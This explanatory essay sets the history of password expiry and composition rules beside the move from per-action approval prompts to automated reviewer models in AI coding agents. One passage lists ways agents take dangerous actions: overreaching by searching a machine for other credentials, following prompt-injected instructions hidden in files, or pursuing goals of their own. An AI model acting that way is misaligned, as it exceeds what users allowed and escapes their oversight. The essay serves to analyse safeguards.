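# What reversals of long-standing security advice teach about revising AI agent safety defaults

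## Background: password rules, standards and AI agent permissions

Many security safeguards depend on a person doing something at set moments. If an office network requires a new password every three months, an employee might change "Spring2024!" to "Summer2024!". If a coding tool requires approval before running each command, a developer might click "approve" for the sixtieth time in a session. Both people have complied with the safeguard, but that doesn't mean they have kept an intruder out or stopped a harmful command.

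For decades, organisations considered it good practice to schedule password changes and to set rules about which characters a password must contain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose guidance many of them followed, advised against both in 2017 and prohibited both in 2025. Clicking to approve an AI agent's actions is a newer practice that spread with AI coding tools. In 2026, the companies that make those tools began using a second AI model to make the approval decisions instead. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developers answering approval prompts face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

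### Password rules and password guessing

Password rotation rules force users to change passwords on a fixed schedule, commonly every 60 or 90 days according to the security news site Dark Reading. Composition rules require passwords to mix character types, such as capitals, digits and symbols. They respond to people's tendency to choose guessable passwords, which NIST's *Strength of Passwords* attributes to the difficulty of memorising arbitrary strings. Rotation limits the damage after an attacker has guessed or stolen a password.

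An attacker can guess a password in two ways, with very different odds of success. Online guessing takes place at the login page, where the service can count failed attempts. The current NIST standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), caps consecutive failures at 100 per account, after which the service must disable the password. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

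Attackers get round such caps by spreading their guesses across many accounts. *ACSC Releases Advisory on Password Spraying Attacks* (2019), from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes password spraying as trying one password against many accounts before moving on to a second, which avoids frequent lockouts. If one in 200 employees at a company with 10,000 accounts used the current season and year as a password, a single guess per account would open 50 accounts and lock none. The security vendor F5 (2018) relayed a firewall administrator's report of such attacks. He said that IT staff at large companies give forgetful employees passwords such as "Spring2018" because they are easy to remember and match the 90-day expiry.

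A careful service stores passwords as hashes, the outputs of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. It mixes a random value called a salt into each one so that two users with the same password have different hashes. In offline guessing, an attacker steals the file of hashes, then hashes guesses on private hardware and looks for matches. No login page counts the failures, and NIST puts the speed attackers can reach at "many billions of hashes per second".

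Suppose the hardware can test ten billion guesses per second. Eight lowercase letters allow 26⁸ combinations, about 209 billion, and the search takes 21 seconds. If each position can hold any of the 95 printable characters on a US keyboard, there are 95⁸ combinations, about 6.6 quadrillion, and the search takes nearly eight days. Composition rules are based on this reasoning, which assumes that users choose each character at random.

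Forced rotation is meant to limit how long a thief can use a stolen password, which otherwise works until somebody changes it. Rotation can also replace a password before a thief has managed to guess it. If the service uses a deliberately slow hash and the thief manages only 10,000 guesses a second, trying all 209 billion lowercase combinations takes 242 days. A user who changes the password 90 days after the theft then has roughly a five in eight chance of doing so before the thief finds it. This too assumes that a thief who eventually recovers the old password cannot work out the new one from it.

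NIST points out that keystroke logging, phishing and social engineering, which don't rely on guessing, work as well on a long, complex password as on a simple one. Composition rules therefore do nothing against these attacks, though rotation at least limits how long a stolen password stays useful.

A third kind of rule uses a blocklist, a list of common or leaked passwords that a system refuses to accept. "Password1!" contains a capital, a digit and a symbol, so it would pass most composition rules, but a blocklist drawn from earlier breaches would reject it.

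### Standards bodies and the force of their wording

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, is a standards body, an organisation that publishes technical rules others adopt. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes it responsible for the minimum security requirements of federal information systems, largely excluding national security systems. The White House budget office obliges agencies to comply. In its Circular A-130, quoted in NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the office expects agencies to bring existing systems into line within a year of a NIST publication and new systems as soon as they go into use.

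Private organisations do not have to use the guidance, but many do because it is free to copy in the United States, few companies employ anyone who could write an equivalent, and suppliers that build login systems for agencies have little reason to design a different product for everyone else. The trade publication Biometric Update reported that contributors to a guide on implementing the 2025 standard came from both government (the US Army and the Department of Veterans Affairs) and identity companies (Ping Identity and Yubico).

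The process is slow and public. NIST says the 2025 revision took almost four years and went through two public drafts, which drew nearly 6,000 comments.

NIST standards use a few capitalised verbs with fixed meanings. SHALL NOT marks a prohibition, while SHOULD NOT marks a practice that Temoshok and colleagues call "discouraged but not prohibited". An agency that kept 90-day password rotation could therefore still pass an audit against the standard under a SHOULD NOT, but would fail under a SHALL NOT.

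In its answers on the 2017 edition, NIST allowed agencies to replace even a required safeguard with another if they could demonstrate that the new one was comparable, which it defined as mitigating the same risks. In NIST's example, an agency that stops comparing an applicant's face with the photograph on an identity document cannot compensate by collecting more data about the document, because the face comparison guards against somebody using a stolen but genuine one. The same test applies to any replacement control, meaning a safeguard that takes over the job of one an organisation withdraws.

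### How an AI agent's action gets permission

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, a surrounding program runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which then proposes its next step. A permission check happens after the model proposes an action and before the program runs it.

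Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

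In applications built on Anthropic's agent software, a proposed command of this kind passes through up to six steps, in an order that Anthropic sets out for developers:

1. Hooks run first. These are small programs that the developer has written to inspect requests, and a hook can deny the deletion outright.
2. The software compares the command with a list of deny rules. A match blocks it, whatever the other settings.
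3. Ask rules come next. A match sends the command out for confirmation, even in a session whose settings would otherwise let it through.
4. The session's permission mode then applies. One mode approves nearly everything that gets this far, another approves file edits within the project, and a third passes commands such as this one to a reviewing model.
5. Allow rules hold standing approvals, for example for running the project's tests.
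6. If no step has settled the matter, the application has to supply a decision, typically by asking the user.

The request to the user at the end is a permission prompt, meaning that the user must approve one proposed action before the agent takes it. If the user agrees, the agent deletes the branches. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal and either looks for another way to do the task or asks what the user meant.

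OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on the company's coding agent, Codex. The sandbox sets technical limits on which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. With the usual settings, Codex may edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. Deleting branches on a remote server requires the network, so Codex would have to ask for approval. The user can then approve the action once or, as OpenAI describes its own practice, approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

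An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of the user. In Codex, it receives the same request the user would have received, at the same boundary, and returns a decision and a reason. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox doesn't change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.

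A properly enforced sandbox blocks every command that would reach outside it, including useful ones, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the branches deleted. A reviewer can consider what the user wanted, but may get it wrong.

The safety default, the safeguard that applies unless the user or an administrator changes the setting, largely determines which of these checks a person has. Office workers under a password rotation rule could not turn it off themselves. When Anthropic introduced its reviewer in March 2026, Claude Code still prompted the user by default for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In current versions, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions start with the reviewer, though users can switch back and administrators can turn it off. As of June 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default.

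### What the check is for, and how to score it

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may overreach by going beyond what the user asked for, such as searching the machine for other credentials when a login fails. It may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. An attacker may try to divert it from the user's task through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported in the same post that it did not see this in practice. Only prompt injection resembles password guessing, because it involves an outsider looking for a way in.

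Three rates describe how well a check does against any of these. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that it stops, the miss rate is the share that it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly blocks. (Anthropic reports the second and third as false-negative and false-positive rates. OpenAI reports the first as recall.)

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless, and a reviewer blocks 17 of the dangerous ones and 49 of the harmless ones. The reviewer's catch rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%, its miss rate is 15%, and its false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. About three quarters of the blocked actions are still harmless, because the agent proposes far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. Blocking everything would raise the catch rate to 100% but make the agent useless.

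Two people could review the same 1,000 actions, each approving 980 and rejecting 20, yet differ completely in how well they catch danger. If exactly 20 actions are dangerous, one person might reject all of them while the other rejects 20 harmless actions and lets every dangerous one run. Their approval rates would be identical, but their catch rates would be 100% and zero. Nobody could distinguish the two from a log of clicks without also knowing which actions were dangerous. A high approval rate is therefore not enough to show approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows from answering many similar approval requests, because attentive and exhausted users would both approve most requests when nearly all are harmless.

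Whether to replace a safeguard that looks cautious depends on what it and the alternative each stop when ordinary people use them, and how much each burdens those people. A prompt before every action looks stricter than a model that approves most actions, just as a 90-day password looks stricter than one that never expires. Researchers could do much of the work of comparing password rules by their effects without help from the people who set them, because breached databases show which passwords people choose. Evidence about agents is harder for outsiders to get, because Anthropic and OpenAI build the models that review actions, hold the records of what their users approve, and ran or commissioned the tests they published in support of the change from prompts to model review.

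## How forced changes and composition rules weakened passwords

### The 1985 argument for expiry dates

The mathematical argument for giving passwords an expiry date is at least forty years old. Burrows (1985), in *Password Usage*, set a maximum life of one year for passwords on US federal systems. This standard came from the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. It reprinted a Defense Department guideline with a formula for the chance that an attacker guesses a password before it expires:

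P = L × R ÷ S

L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of passwords the system could have generated. An attacker who never repeats a guess makes L × R guesses in one lifetime. If all S passwords are equally likely, the chance of success is L × R / S, the share of passwords the attacker has tried. The formula holds only while L × R is smaller than S, because beyond that point the attacker has tried every password.

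For eight random lower-case letters, S is about 209 billion, and the formula gives these chances:

| Guessing speed | Password lasts 90 days | Password lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 a minute (a dial-up line in 1985) | 0.0005% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 a second | 3.7% | 15% |
| 10,000 a second | 37% | 100%, after 242 days |
| 10 billion a second | 100%, after 21 seconds | 100%, after 21 seconds |

Password expiry matters only when attackers guess neither too slowly nor too fast. An attacker guessing over a dial-up line had almost no chance of success, with or without expiry. If an attacker has modern hardware and a stolen file of fast hashes, users would have to change their passwords every few seconds for expiry to help.

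Even inside that band, extra length lowers P more than a shorter lifetime does. Moving from yearly to 90-day changes divides P by about four, while one more random letter divides it by 26. In its worked example, the Defense Department assumed 8.5 guesses a minute and calculated how long a password had to be to keep the chance of a correct guess to one in a million. A six-month lifetime required 8.72 letters and a twelve-month lifetime required 8.94. Both round up to nine, and the guideline concluded that lifetime was not the critical factor as long as users changed the password at least once a year.

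The guideline also recommended that computers generate every password, because many of the ones people make up are easy to guess. At each change, the system would display a new random password and the user would type it twice. Burrows explained that changing a password removes the risk from a stolen one if the new password is "totally independent" of the old. But the standard itself, unlike the guideline, let users choose their own passwords, at random "if possible". When an organisation set expiry dates for passwords that people made up, the formula no longer described the risk.

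### What rotation does to a patient attacker

P is the chance of guessing one password, but an account under 90-day rotation has about four passwords a year. An attacker who can keep testing guesses against the current password gets a new chance with each one. At 1,000 guesses a second, the chance of breaking into the account within a year is 15.1% if the password never changes and 14.3% if it changes every quarter. So rotation hardly affects whether the attacker gets in, and mainly limits how long each guessed password stays useful.

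Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot analysed this problem in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies* (2015). An attacker who can try every possible password within a year is certain to find one that never changes. If the user switches to a new random password halfway through the year, the attacker can try half the possibilities in each six months, and so has a one in two chance of missing each password. The chance of missing both is one in four, so the attacker still succeeds 75% of the time.

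If a user has n random passwords over the year, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. That is 68% for quarterly changes, 65% for monthly changes and 63% for daily ones. However often the user changes the password, the chance never drops below 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

The floor exists because a change can also help the attacker. While the password stays the same, each wrong guess narrows the search. A change makes the ruled-out guesses possible again, which sets the attacker back, but the new password may also be one the attacker was about to try.

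These are the best figures rotation can achieve against such an attacker, because they assume that every new password is random. Chiasson and van Oorschot also considered modern hardware and how people actually choose passwords. According to *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2018), they found that users can no longer change passwords faster than attackers could crack them.

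### How people chose the next password

By 2010, organisations had been expiring passwords for 25 years. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, knew of no earlier attempt to measure whether the new passwords kept out someone who had the old ones. The best hint they found was a 1999 study in which half of 139 questionnaire respondents said their passwords shared a common element. Some used a numbered series such as "name1", "name2", "name3".

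Their own data came from the University of North Carolina, where students and staff used a single password for email, payroll and benefits and had to change it every three months. The university gave them 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts, with four to 15 successive passwords per account and no account names. Using standard cracking tools and then their own method, they recovered 31,075 of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

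They then took the part of an attacker who knows an old password and wants a later one. They drew up a list of 534 small edits that a user might make, such as:

- replacing one digit or symbol with another ("tar!heel1" becomes "tar!heel2")
- adding the next number in sequence ("dance#7" becomes "dance#78")
- moving a block of characters ("$steve27" becomes "27$steve")
- swapping a letter for a symbol that looks like it ("raven#1&" becomes "r@ven#1&").

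Zhang and colleagues used four fifths of the accounts to train a program to find which edits, alone or combined, most often turned an old password into a later one. The program then tried those edits on the remaining fifth, roughly from most to least common. They repeated this until every account had been tested, and averaged the results over at least ten rounds with different pairs of passwords. The most common single edit changed a 1 to a 2, followed by 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and then "!" to "@", which are adjacent on the top row of a US keyboard.

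In the offline test, the program could combine up to three edits and make unlimited guesses. It found the later password in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. A successful search took only about 8,400 guesses. Slow hashing, normally a good defence against a thief with a file of hashes, gives little protection here because even at 10,000 guesses a second, 8,400 guesses take less than a second.

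For the online test, the program used only the 50 most productive edits, one at a time. It broke 17% of accounts and needed between four and five guesses on average when it succeeded. With a strict limit of five guesses, it broke 13%, and with a limit of ten, 18%. Habib and colleagues quote the 17% figure as though five guesses were the maximum.

Users who had edited an old password once tended to do it again, though not always with the same kind of edit. Among accounts with an earlier edit from the list, the program broke 63% offline, and 39% within about four online guesses. Of users who had once swapped a character for a look-alike, or for the other character on the same key, only 5% later made that kind of swap again, but 75% made some edit from the full list.

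These shares leave out the accounts with the strongest passwords, because the test needed an old password the researchers could crack. If the method had failed on every account they left out, it would still have broken 31% of all 10,374 accounts offline and about 10% within five online guesses. The results may also understate the problem, because the list of edits was far from complete and the later password was not always the next one, so the user might have edited it several times in between.

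The offline figure also assumes that the attacker has something to test thousands of guesses on, such as a second stolen file of hashes or a document encrypted with the new password. A thief who stole the passwords once and then lost access can test guesses only on the login page, where the 13% and 18% figures apply.

### Whether people also chose worse passwords

Critics of rotation often made the broader claim that people who must keep thinking up passwords settle for simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no comparable passwords from a system without expiry. They repeated an anecdote about a user whose system remembered a fixed number of his old passwords to stop him reusing them. He changed his password again and again until his favourite dropped off the list, then went back to it.

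Habib and colleagues looked for signs of this broader damage in two surveys of US adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. In the first, 356 people described how they managed their main work password. About 67% had created their latest one by modifying the one before, most often by capitalising a letter (30%) or increasing a character by one, as in "dance#7" to "dance#8" (17%). The researchers estimated that 24% had made up a completely new password.

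Habib and colleagues found that people who had to change their passwords more often were no more likely to reuse passwords from other accounts and did not report more lockouts. When asked to compare their latest password with the one before, 66% rated it about as strong and 25% rated it stronger. The researchers concluded that rotation might have neither the harms critics feared nor the benefits supporters hoped for.

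The surveys are fairly good evidence that people edit their old passwords to make new ones, since respondents had little reason to make this up and the North Carolina passwords show the same habit. They are much weaker evidence about password strength, because respondents were rating their own passwords, and earlier research that Habib and colleagues cite found that people overestimate how much a few added digits help. The surveys found no sign that rotation made passwords weaker from the start, though they can't rule it out. The evidence better supports the narrower criticism that a replacement password is often weak against someone who knows the old one, which is the person it is meant to keep out.

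Rotation also took time. Habib and colleagues cite a NIST survey of 4,573 US Department of Commerce employees, who had an average of nine work passwords each. An employee on a 90-day schedule spent an estimated 12.4 hours a year changing passwords, and one on a 60-day schedule spent an estimated 18.6 hours. In that survey too, 68% made new passwords by slightly changing their old ones.

Even so, most people under these rules believed in them. In the workplace survey, 82% agreed that frequent expiry made a break-in less likely. Of the 260 respondents whose passwords expired, only ten thought that passwords should never expire.

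### When a change still shuts an intruder out

The respondents were partly right, because a scheduled change may end an intrusion that nobody has noticed, such as a thief reading an employee's email with a stolen password. Under 90-day rotation, a thief who steals a password at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. The North Carolina figures also give rotation some support, since an attacker limited to five guesses failed on 87% of the accounts tested.

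Habib and colleagues mention that expiry might also appeal to organisations where employees share passwords, because a forced change eventually shuts out people who have left. They suggest that such organisations would do better to give staff a safer way of working together.

How much a forced password change helps depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder who copies the customer database on the first day loses nothing when the password expires three months later. The defender of expiry whom Zhang and colleagues quote conceded in 2006 that expiry helps only against an attacker who plans to keep coming back. Even that attacker may have used the first visit to set up another way in.

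The risk also depends on how many old passwords the attacker holds. An attacker with one old password and five guesses at a particular mailbox will fail about seven times in eight. With 1,000 old passwords from one organisation, the attacker could expect to get back into about 130 accounts at the North Carolina rate, and might need only one.

Later advice replaced the schedule with a forced change when there is evidence of theft. This deals with known thefts much faster but does nothing about undetected ones, so an organisation that drops rotation gives up some protection. Where people just edited their old password each quarter, though, that protection was much less reliable than the 1985 argument assumed.

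The argument still works well for secrets that computers generate and store. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key on its server. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

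So expiry periods for website certificates were getting shorter just as NIST was prohibiting scheduled changes for passwords. The two decisions are consistent because renewal software can generate a new random key each time, and a thief who copied the old key learns nothing about the new one. Nobody has to remember the key, so nobody is tempted to make a small, predictable change to the old one. The 63% floor is also irrelevant, because the keys are far too long to find by exhaustive search and the purpose of renewal is to cut off someone who has stolen one. A site that renews its certificate but keeps the same key loses this benefit, much like an employee who changes "Spring2024!" to "Summer2024!".

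The Defense Department guideline had proposed something similar for people. Besides machine-generated passwords, it described one-time passwords for very sensitive systems. A hand-held device could generate a new one for each login.

### How NIST scored composition rules

Composition rules also began with a reasonable worry about the passwords people choose. Burrows warned that letter-only passwords encourage people to use their initials, a relative's name or their home town, and recommended drawing on all 95 printable characters. A composition rule slightly weakens passwords that a computer picks at random, because it excludes some combinations. Requiring at least one digit removes 41% of all eight-character combinations. The rule can help only if it steers people away from the guessable passwords they would otherwise pick.

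In 2004, NIST tried to quantify that help. The White House budget office had defined four levels of assurance for people logging in to government services. *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (Burr, Polk and Dodson, 2004) set the technical requirements for each level and added an appendix on estimating password strength. (Burr later said he regretted much of his password advice.) The appendix measured strength in bits of entropy. A password with n bits of entropy is supposed to be as hard to guess as a random choice among 2ⁿ possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

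Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies by Attacking Large Sets of Revealed Passwords*, reproduce the scoring rules for passwords that users choose themselves:

- The first character is worth 4 bits.
- Characters two to eight are worth 2 bits each.
- Characters nine to 20 are worth 1.5 bits each, and any beyond that 1 bit each.
- A composition rule that requires both capitals and non-letters adds 6 bits.
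- Checking the password against an extensive dictionary adds up to 6 bits.

NIST estimated that an eight-character password has 4 + (7 × 2) = 18 bits of entropy. A composition rule raises this to 24, and adding a dictionary check raises it to 30. Eight random lower-case letters have nearly 38 bits, so NIST was already allowing for the fact that users don't choose at random. It also noted that people would often put the required characters at the beginning or end, and it meant the 6 bits for a composition rule as a modest allowance for a rule people would follow predictably.

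The score then determined how many guesses a system could allow. According to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), an attacker was to have no more than one chance in 1,024 of guessing a password over its lifetime at Level 1, and one in 16,384 at Level 2. Dividing 2ⁿ by these figures gives the number of guesses a system could permit over the life of an eight-character password:

| Rules in force | Score | Guesses at Level 1 | Guesses at Level 2 |
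|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 18 bits | 256 | 16 |
| Composition rule | 24 bits | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| Composition rule and dictionary check | 30 bits | 1,048,576 | 65,536 |

A composition rule thus allowed an agency to tolerate 64 times as many guesses. Regular password changes could raise the daily limit further, because the total allowance applied to each password's lifetime. At Level 1 with a composition rule, the scheme allowed about 45 guesses a day against a password that lasted a year, and about 182 against one that lasted 90 days. An agency could use either rule to justify a looser lockout policy, which would make its accounts less safe than before if the score was wrong.

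Weir and colleagues quote the NIST document's admission that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose" under particular rules.

### Cracking real passwords to check the score

The data came from a series of break-ins. The largest was at RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks, where an attacker stole more than 32 million passwords and posted them online. Weir and colleagues shuffled the list and divided it into batches of a million. They used five batches to learn which passwords were most common, then tried those against a different batch, starting with the most common.

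To imitate rules about minimum length, they kept only the passwords that would have satisfied each rule. They then made as many guesses as the NIST formula allowed at Level 1, where no more than about 0.1% of the passwords should have fallen:

| Minimum length | NIST score | Guesses allowed | Passwords cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 16 bits | 64 | 3.21% |
| 8 characters | 18 bits | 256 | 6.04% |
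| 9 characters | 19.5 bits | 724 | 7.19% |
| 10 characters | 21 bits | 2,048 | 7.12% |

At eight characters, the attack cracked about 60 times as many passwords as the standard permitted. At Level 2, it cracked 2.19% of passwords in only 16 guesses, more than 350 times the permitted share. Raising the minimum length from seven characters to nine made things worse, because the formula allowed more guesses against longer passwords, and those guesses helped the attacker more than the added length hindered it.

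The formula made the weakest passwords look much safer than they were, but it also made many good ones look weak. It implied that 65,536 guesses would crack every password of seven or more characters, with the share cracked rising steadily. In the test, 50,000 guesses cracked just over a quarter of those passwords.

Entropy is an average, so it can be high even when many users choose the passwords that attackers try first. If one user in 20 on a site chooses "123456" and everyone else has a random 40-bit password, an attacker who tries "123456" on every account gets into 5% of them. Yet the entropy across the site is about 38 bits, which would mean odds of one in several hundred billion for a single guess if all passwords were equally likely.

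Weir and colleagues concluded that no adjustment to the points would fix this. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau studied the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users and found that nobody can estimate this kind of entropy from a sample of any realistic size. He developed alternative measures of how hard passwords are to guess. NIST now acknowledges that the entropy of user-chosen passwords is hard to estimate, and bases its guidance mainly on length.

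### How people met the requirements

Weir and colleagues looked at RockYou passwords of seven or more characters that mixed digits with other characters, and found that 77% had the digits at the end. An attacker could crack 11% of such passwords just by adding a "1" to each guess.

Capitals were no less predictable. Among seven-letter strings from passwords with at least one capital, 54% were entirely in capitals and 36% had a capital only at the start, so an attacker who tried those two patterns would cover about nine in ten. The most popular passwords containing a capital included "PASSWORD", "ILOVEYOU" and "Princess".

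Symbol placement varied more. The most common pattern in seven-character passwords with a symbol, six letters followed by the symbol, accounted for only 28.5% of them. Users who included both a symbol and a digit more often put the digit last. Weir and colleagues thought this might be a side effect of rotation, since people who are used to increasing a number by one at each change need a number at the end.

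The cracking results show some benefit from composition rules. When the researchers kept only passwords with a digit, the attack progressed much more slowly over its first hundred million guesses. Passwords with a symbol resisted the attack better than those with a digit or a capital, even in the first thousand guesses. For passwords with capitals and those with symbols, the attack started fast and then levelled off, which suggests that some users had complied with a weak password, while a larger group had chosen fairly resistant ones.

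An online attacker with only a few guesses per account looks for people who choose passwords like "Password!1", and a blocklist is meant to block those passwords. When Weir and colleagues removed the 50,000 most common passwords, 4,096 guesses cracked 0.85% of the remaining passwords of seven or more characters. That was still nearly nine times the Level 1 limit, but far lower than with a length requirement alone.

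### Whether the tests reflected real rules and real break-ins

Weir and colleagues tested these rules on RockYou passwords that happened to comply, so most of the users who chose them had added capitals or symbols voluntarily. Those users may have cared more about security than people who add an exclamation mark only because a site requires it. There was some sign of this in the data. Passwords with a capital were slightly longer on average, and 7.9% of them also contained a symbol, compared with 3.2% of passwords without a capital. If these users did care more, the test made composition rules look better than they would be in practice.

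The university in North Carolina enforced a composition rule that required every password to have at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. Zhang and colleagues still recovered 61% of the passwords using two computers that they also used for other work. Cracking was easier because the university had stored the passwords with a fast hash and no salt. Most of the passwords were open to offline cracking despite the rule, but the study had no comparison group of users without it, so it can't show whether the rule made passwords stronger or weaker.

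Zhang and colleagues also sorted the accounts into five equal groups by password strength, estimated with NIST's scoring method, and tested how often the program could work out a later password from an earlier one. It succeeded for 54% of accounts in the weakest group, 22% in the next, and then 44%, 43% and 40% in the three strongest. A possible explanation, which they said needed further testing, is that people who have put effort into a good password are reluctant to start again, so they edit it instead. If that is right, strict composition rules make rotation less effective.

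RockYou accounts were also worth little to their owners, and people may take more care with a password for a bank or an employer. Weir and colleagues accepted this objection but noted that an attacker had once got into Twitter because an administrator's password was "happiness". The North Carolina accounts gave access to payroll, so they are better evidence of how people choose passwords for important accounts.

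Zhang, Weir and their colleagues measured how quickly a program could find passwords, and Habib and colleagues recorded what people said they did. None of them counted break-ins. To find out whether either rule made organisations safer, researchers would need records of break-ins at similar organisations with different rules. They would also have to separate break-ins that began with a guessed password from those that began with phishing or malware.

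For rotation, the lack of such records matters less than it might seem, because Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether the rule did its job of stopping someone with an old password from getting back in. They could not measure how often real intruders try this, or how much damage intruders do before the next scheduled change. Without those numbers, we can't judge whether shutting out some undetected intruders was worth 12 hours of each employee's year.

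## How standards bodies withdrew the rules, and why many organisations kept them

### From a yearly maximum to 90 days

The 1985 federal password standard (Burrows) was much less strict than the rules office workers later lived under. It required users to change passwords at least once a year and did not require a mix of character types. A four-digit PIN met the minimum, which was four characters from a set of at least ten, or 10,000 combinations. Security officers had to choose the shortest practical password lifetime, but they also had to weigh the cost of each change and how easily the owner could adopt a new password. If they suspected a password had been stolen, they had to replace it within one working day.

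The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985), which Burrows reprinted, recommended the same one-year maximum password lifetime to protect against unknown threats, and a shorter one where managers knew of a particular threat. It suggested that software let local security managers set the lifetime.

Later rules set shorter password lifetimes. The Department of Energy's *Password Guide* (1999) required a change at least every six months. A Defense Department control reproduced in STIG Viewer's *IAIA 1* required a change at least every 90 days and a mixture of letters, digits and special characters. It also required each new password to differ from the old one in at least four characters, which would have stopped a user from changing "dance#7" to "dance#8". But a user could still change "$steve27" to "27$steve" if the software compared the passwords position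 by position, because seven of the eight positions differ.

According to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, the Purdue computer scientist Gene Spafford traced regular password changes to 1970s military mainframes that had no network connection. He wrote in 2006 that this "best practice" was folk wisdom.

### What the 2004 guidance required

In 2017, press reports attributed the 90-day password rule to one man, Bill Burr. *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), published by Fortune, reported that Burr wrote a 2003 NIST appendix recommending mixed characters and a new password every 90 days. *The man who wrote those password rules has a new tip* (MacDailyNews, 2017) quoted the Wall Street Journal interview behind the story, which called the appendix "a sort of Hammurabi Code of passwords" for federal agencies, universities and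 large companies.

The appendix contains no 90-day rule and mentions scheduled password changes only in two worked examples. It is part of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, which Burr wrote with two colleagues and NIST first issued in June 2004. A reissue in April 2006 lists NIST's corrections to the guideline, none of which changed the appendix.

In the first, a system assigns each user six random characters, locks the account for a minute after three wrong guesses and replaces the password every ten years. NIST estimated that an attacker would need about 90 years to use up the guesses allowed at Level 2. (At three guesses a minute, it would be nearer 30.)

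In the second, users choose their own eight-character passwords, subject to a composition rule and a dictionary check, and change them every two years. Six failed attempts in a row lock the account for a day, so an attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses in a password's lifetime. NIST's scoring formula allowed 65,536 guesses, so by that formula the password could have lasted 30 years.

The appendix did not require composition rules either. They raised a password's score, but designers could reach the same score in other ways. Twelve characters with no further rule scored 24 bits, the same as eight characters with a composition rule. Burr and his co-authors even suggested that a system could drop fixed rules, grade each password and accept any that scored high enough.

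They also admitted how little they knew. They had based the scores on experiments from around 1950 in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. They called it "a big assumption" that passwords resemble English and warned readers to treat the scores as no more than "a very rough rule of thumb". NIST wanted data on real passwords, but the system administrators who had it were "understandably reluctant" to share it. NIST also warned that rules forcing passwords to look random would backfire, because people would write their passwords down and stick them to their monitors.

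### How a formula turned into a quarterly change

CSUSM's *8060.S000 Access Control Appendix A Compliant Password Examples*, a California State University standard, suggests how an organisation could start from NIST's formula and end up with a 90-day expiry rule. It lists settings that meet NIST's Level 1, the first of which is an eight-character password with a composition rule, a 90-day lifetime and a 25-minute lockout after three failed logins.

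NIST's formula allowed 16,384 guesses against such a password. An attacker who makes three guesses every 25 minutes makes 15,552 in 90 days, just under the limit, but about 63,000 in a year. To let passwords last a year, the university would have had to lengthen the lockout to about 96 minutes. The formula therefore meant choosing between making everyone change passwords four times a year and imposing a lockout of over an hour and a half on anyone who mistyped three times. The university's second example shows the same trade-off, pairing a 180-day lifetime with a 50-minute lockout.

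The third example is harder to explain this way. It requires 15 characters, has no composition rule, and sets a 180-day password lifetime and a 30-minute lockout. NIST scored 15 characters at 28.5 bits, which allowed about 370,000 guesses at Level 1. An attacker facing that lockout would need seven years to make that many guesses. The formula therefore didn't justify a change every six months, so the university was probably following habit or some other rule.

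One university's examples show that a 90-day password change rule could comply with the 2004 guidance even though the guidance didn't require it, so an administrator could honestly describe the rule as meeting NIST's requirements. Other organisations may have arrived at their rules differently.

Burr still accepted the blame, telling the Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." He complained that the rules drive people "bananas" and that users don't pick good passwords whatever you do. He also described a user changing "Pa55word!1" to "Pa55word!2", the kind of edit Zhang and colleagues had measured in 2010.

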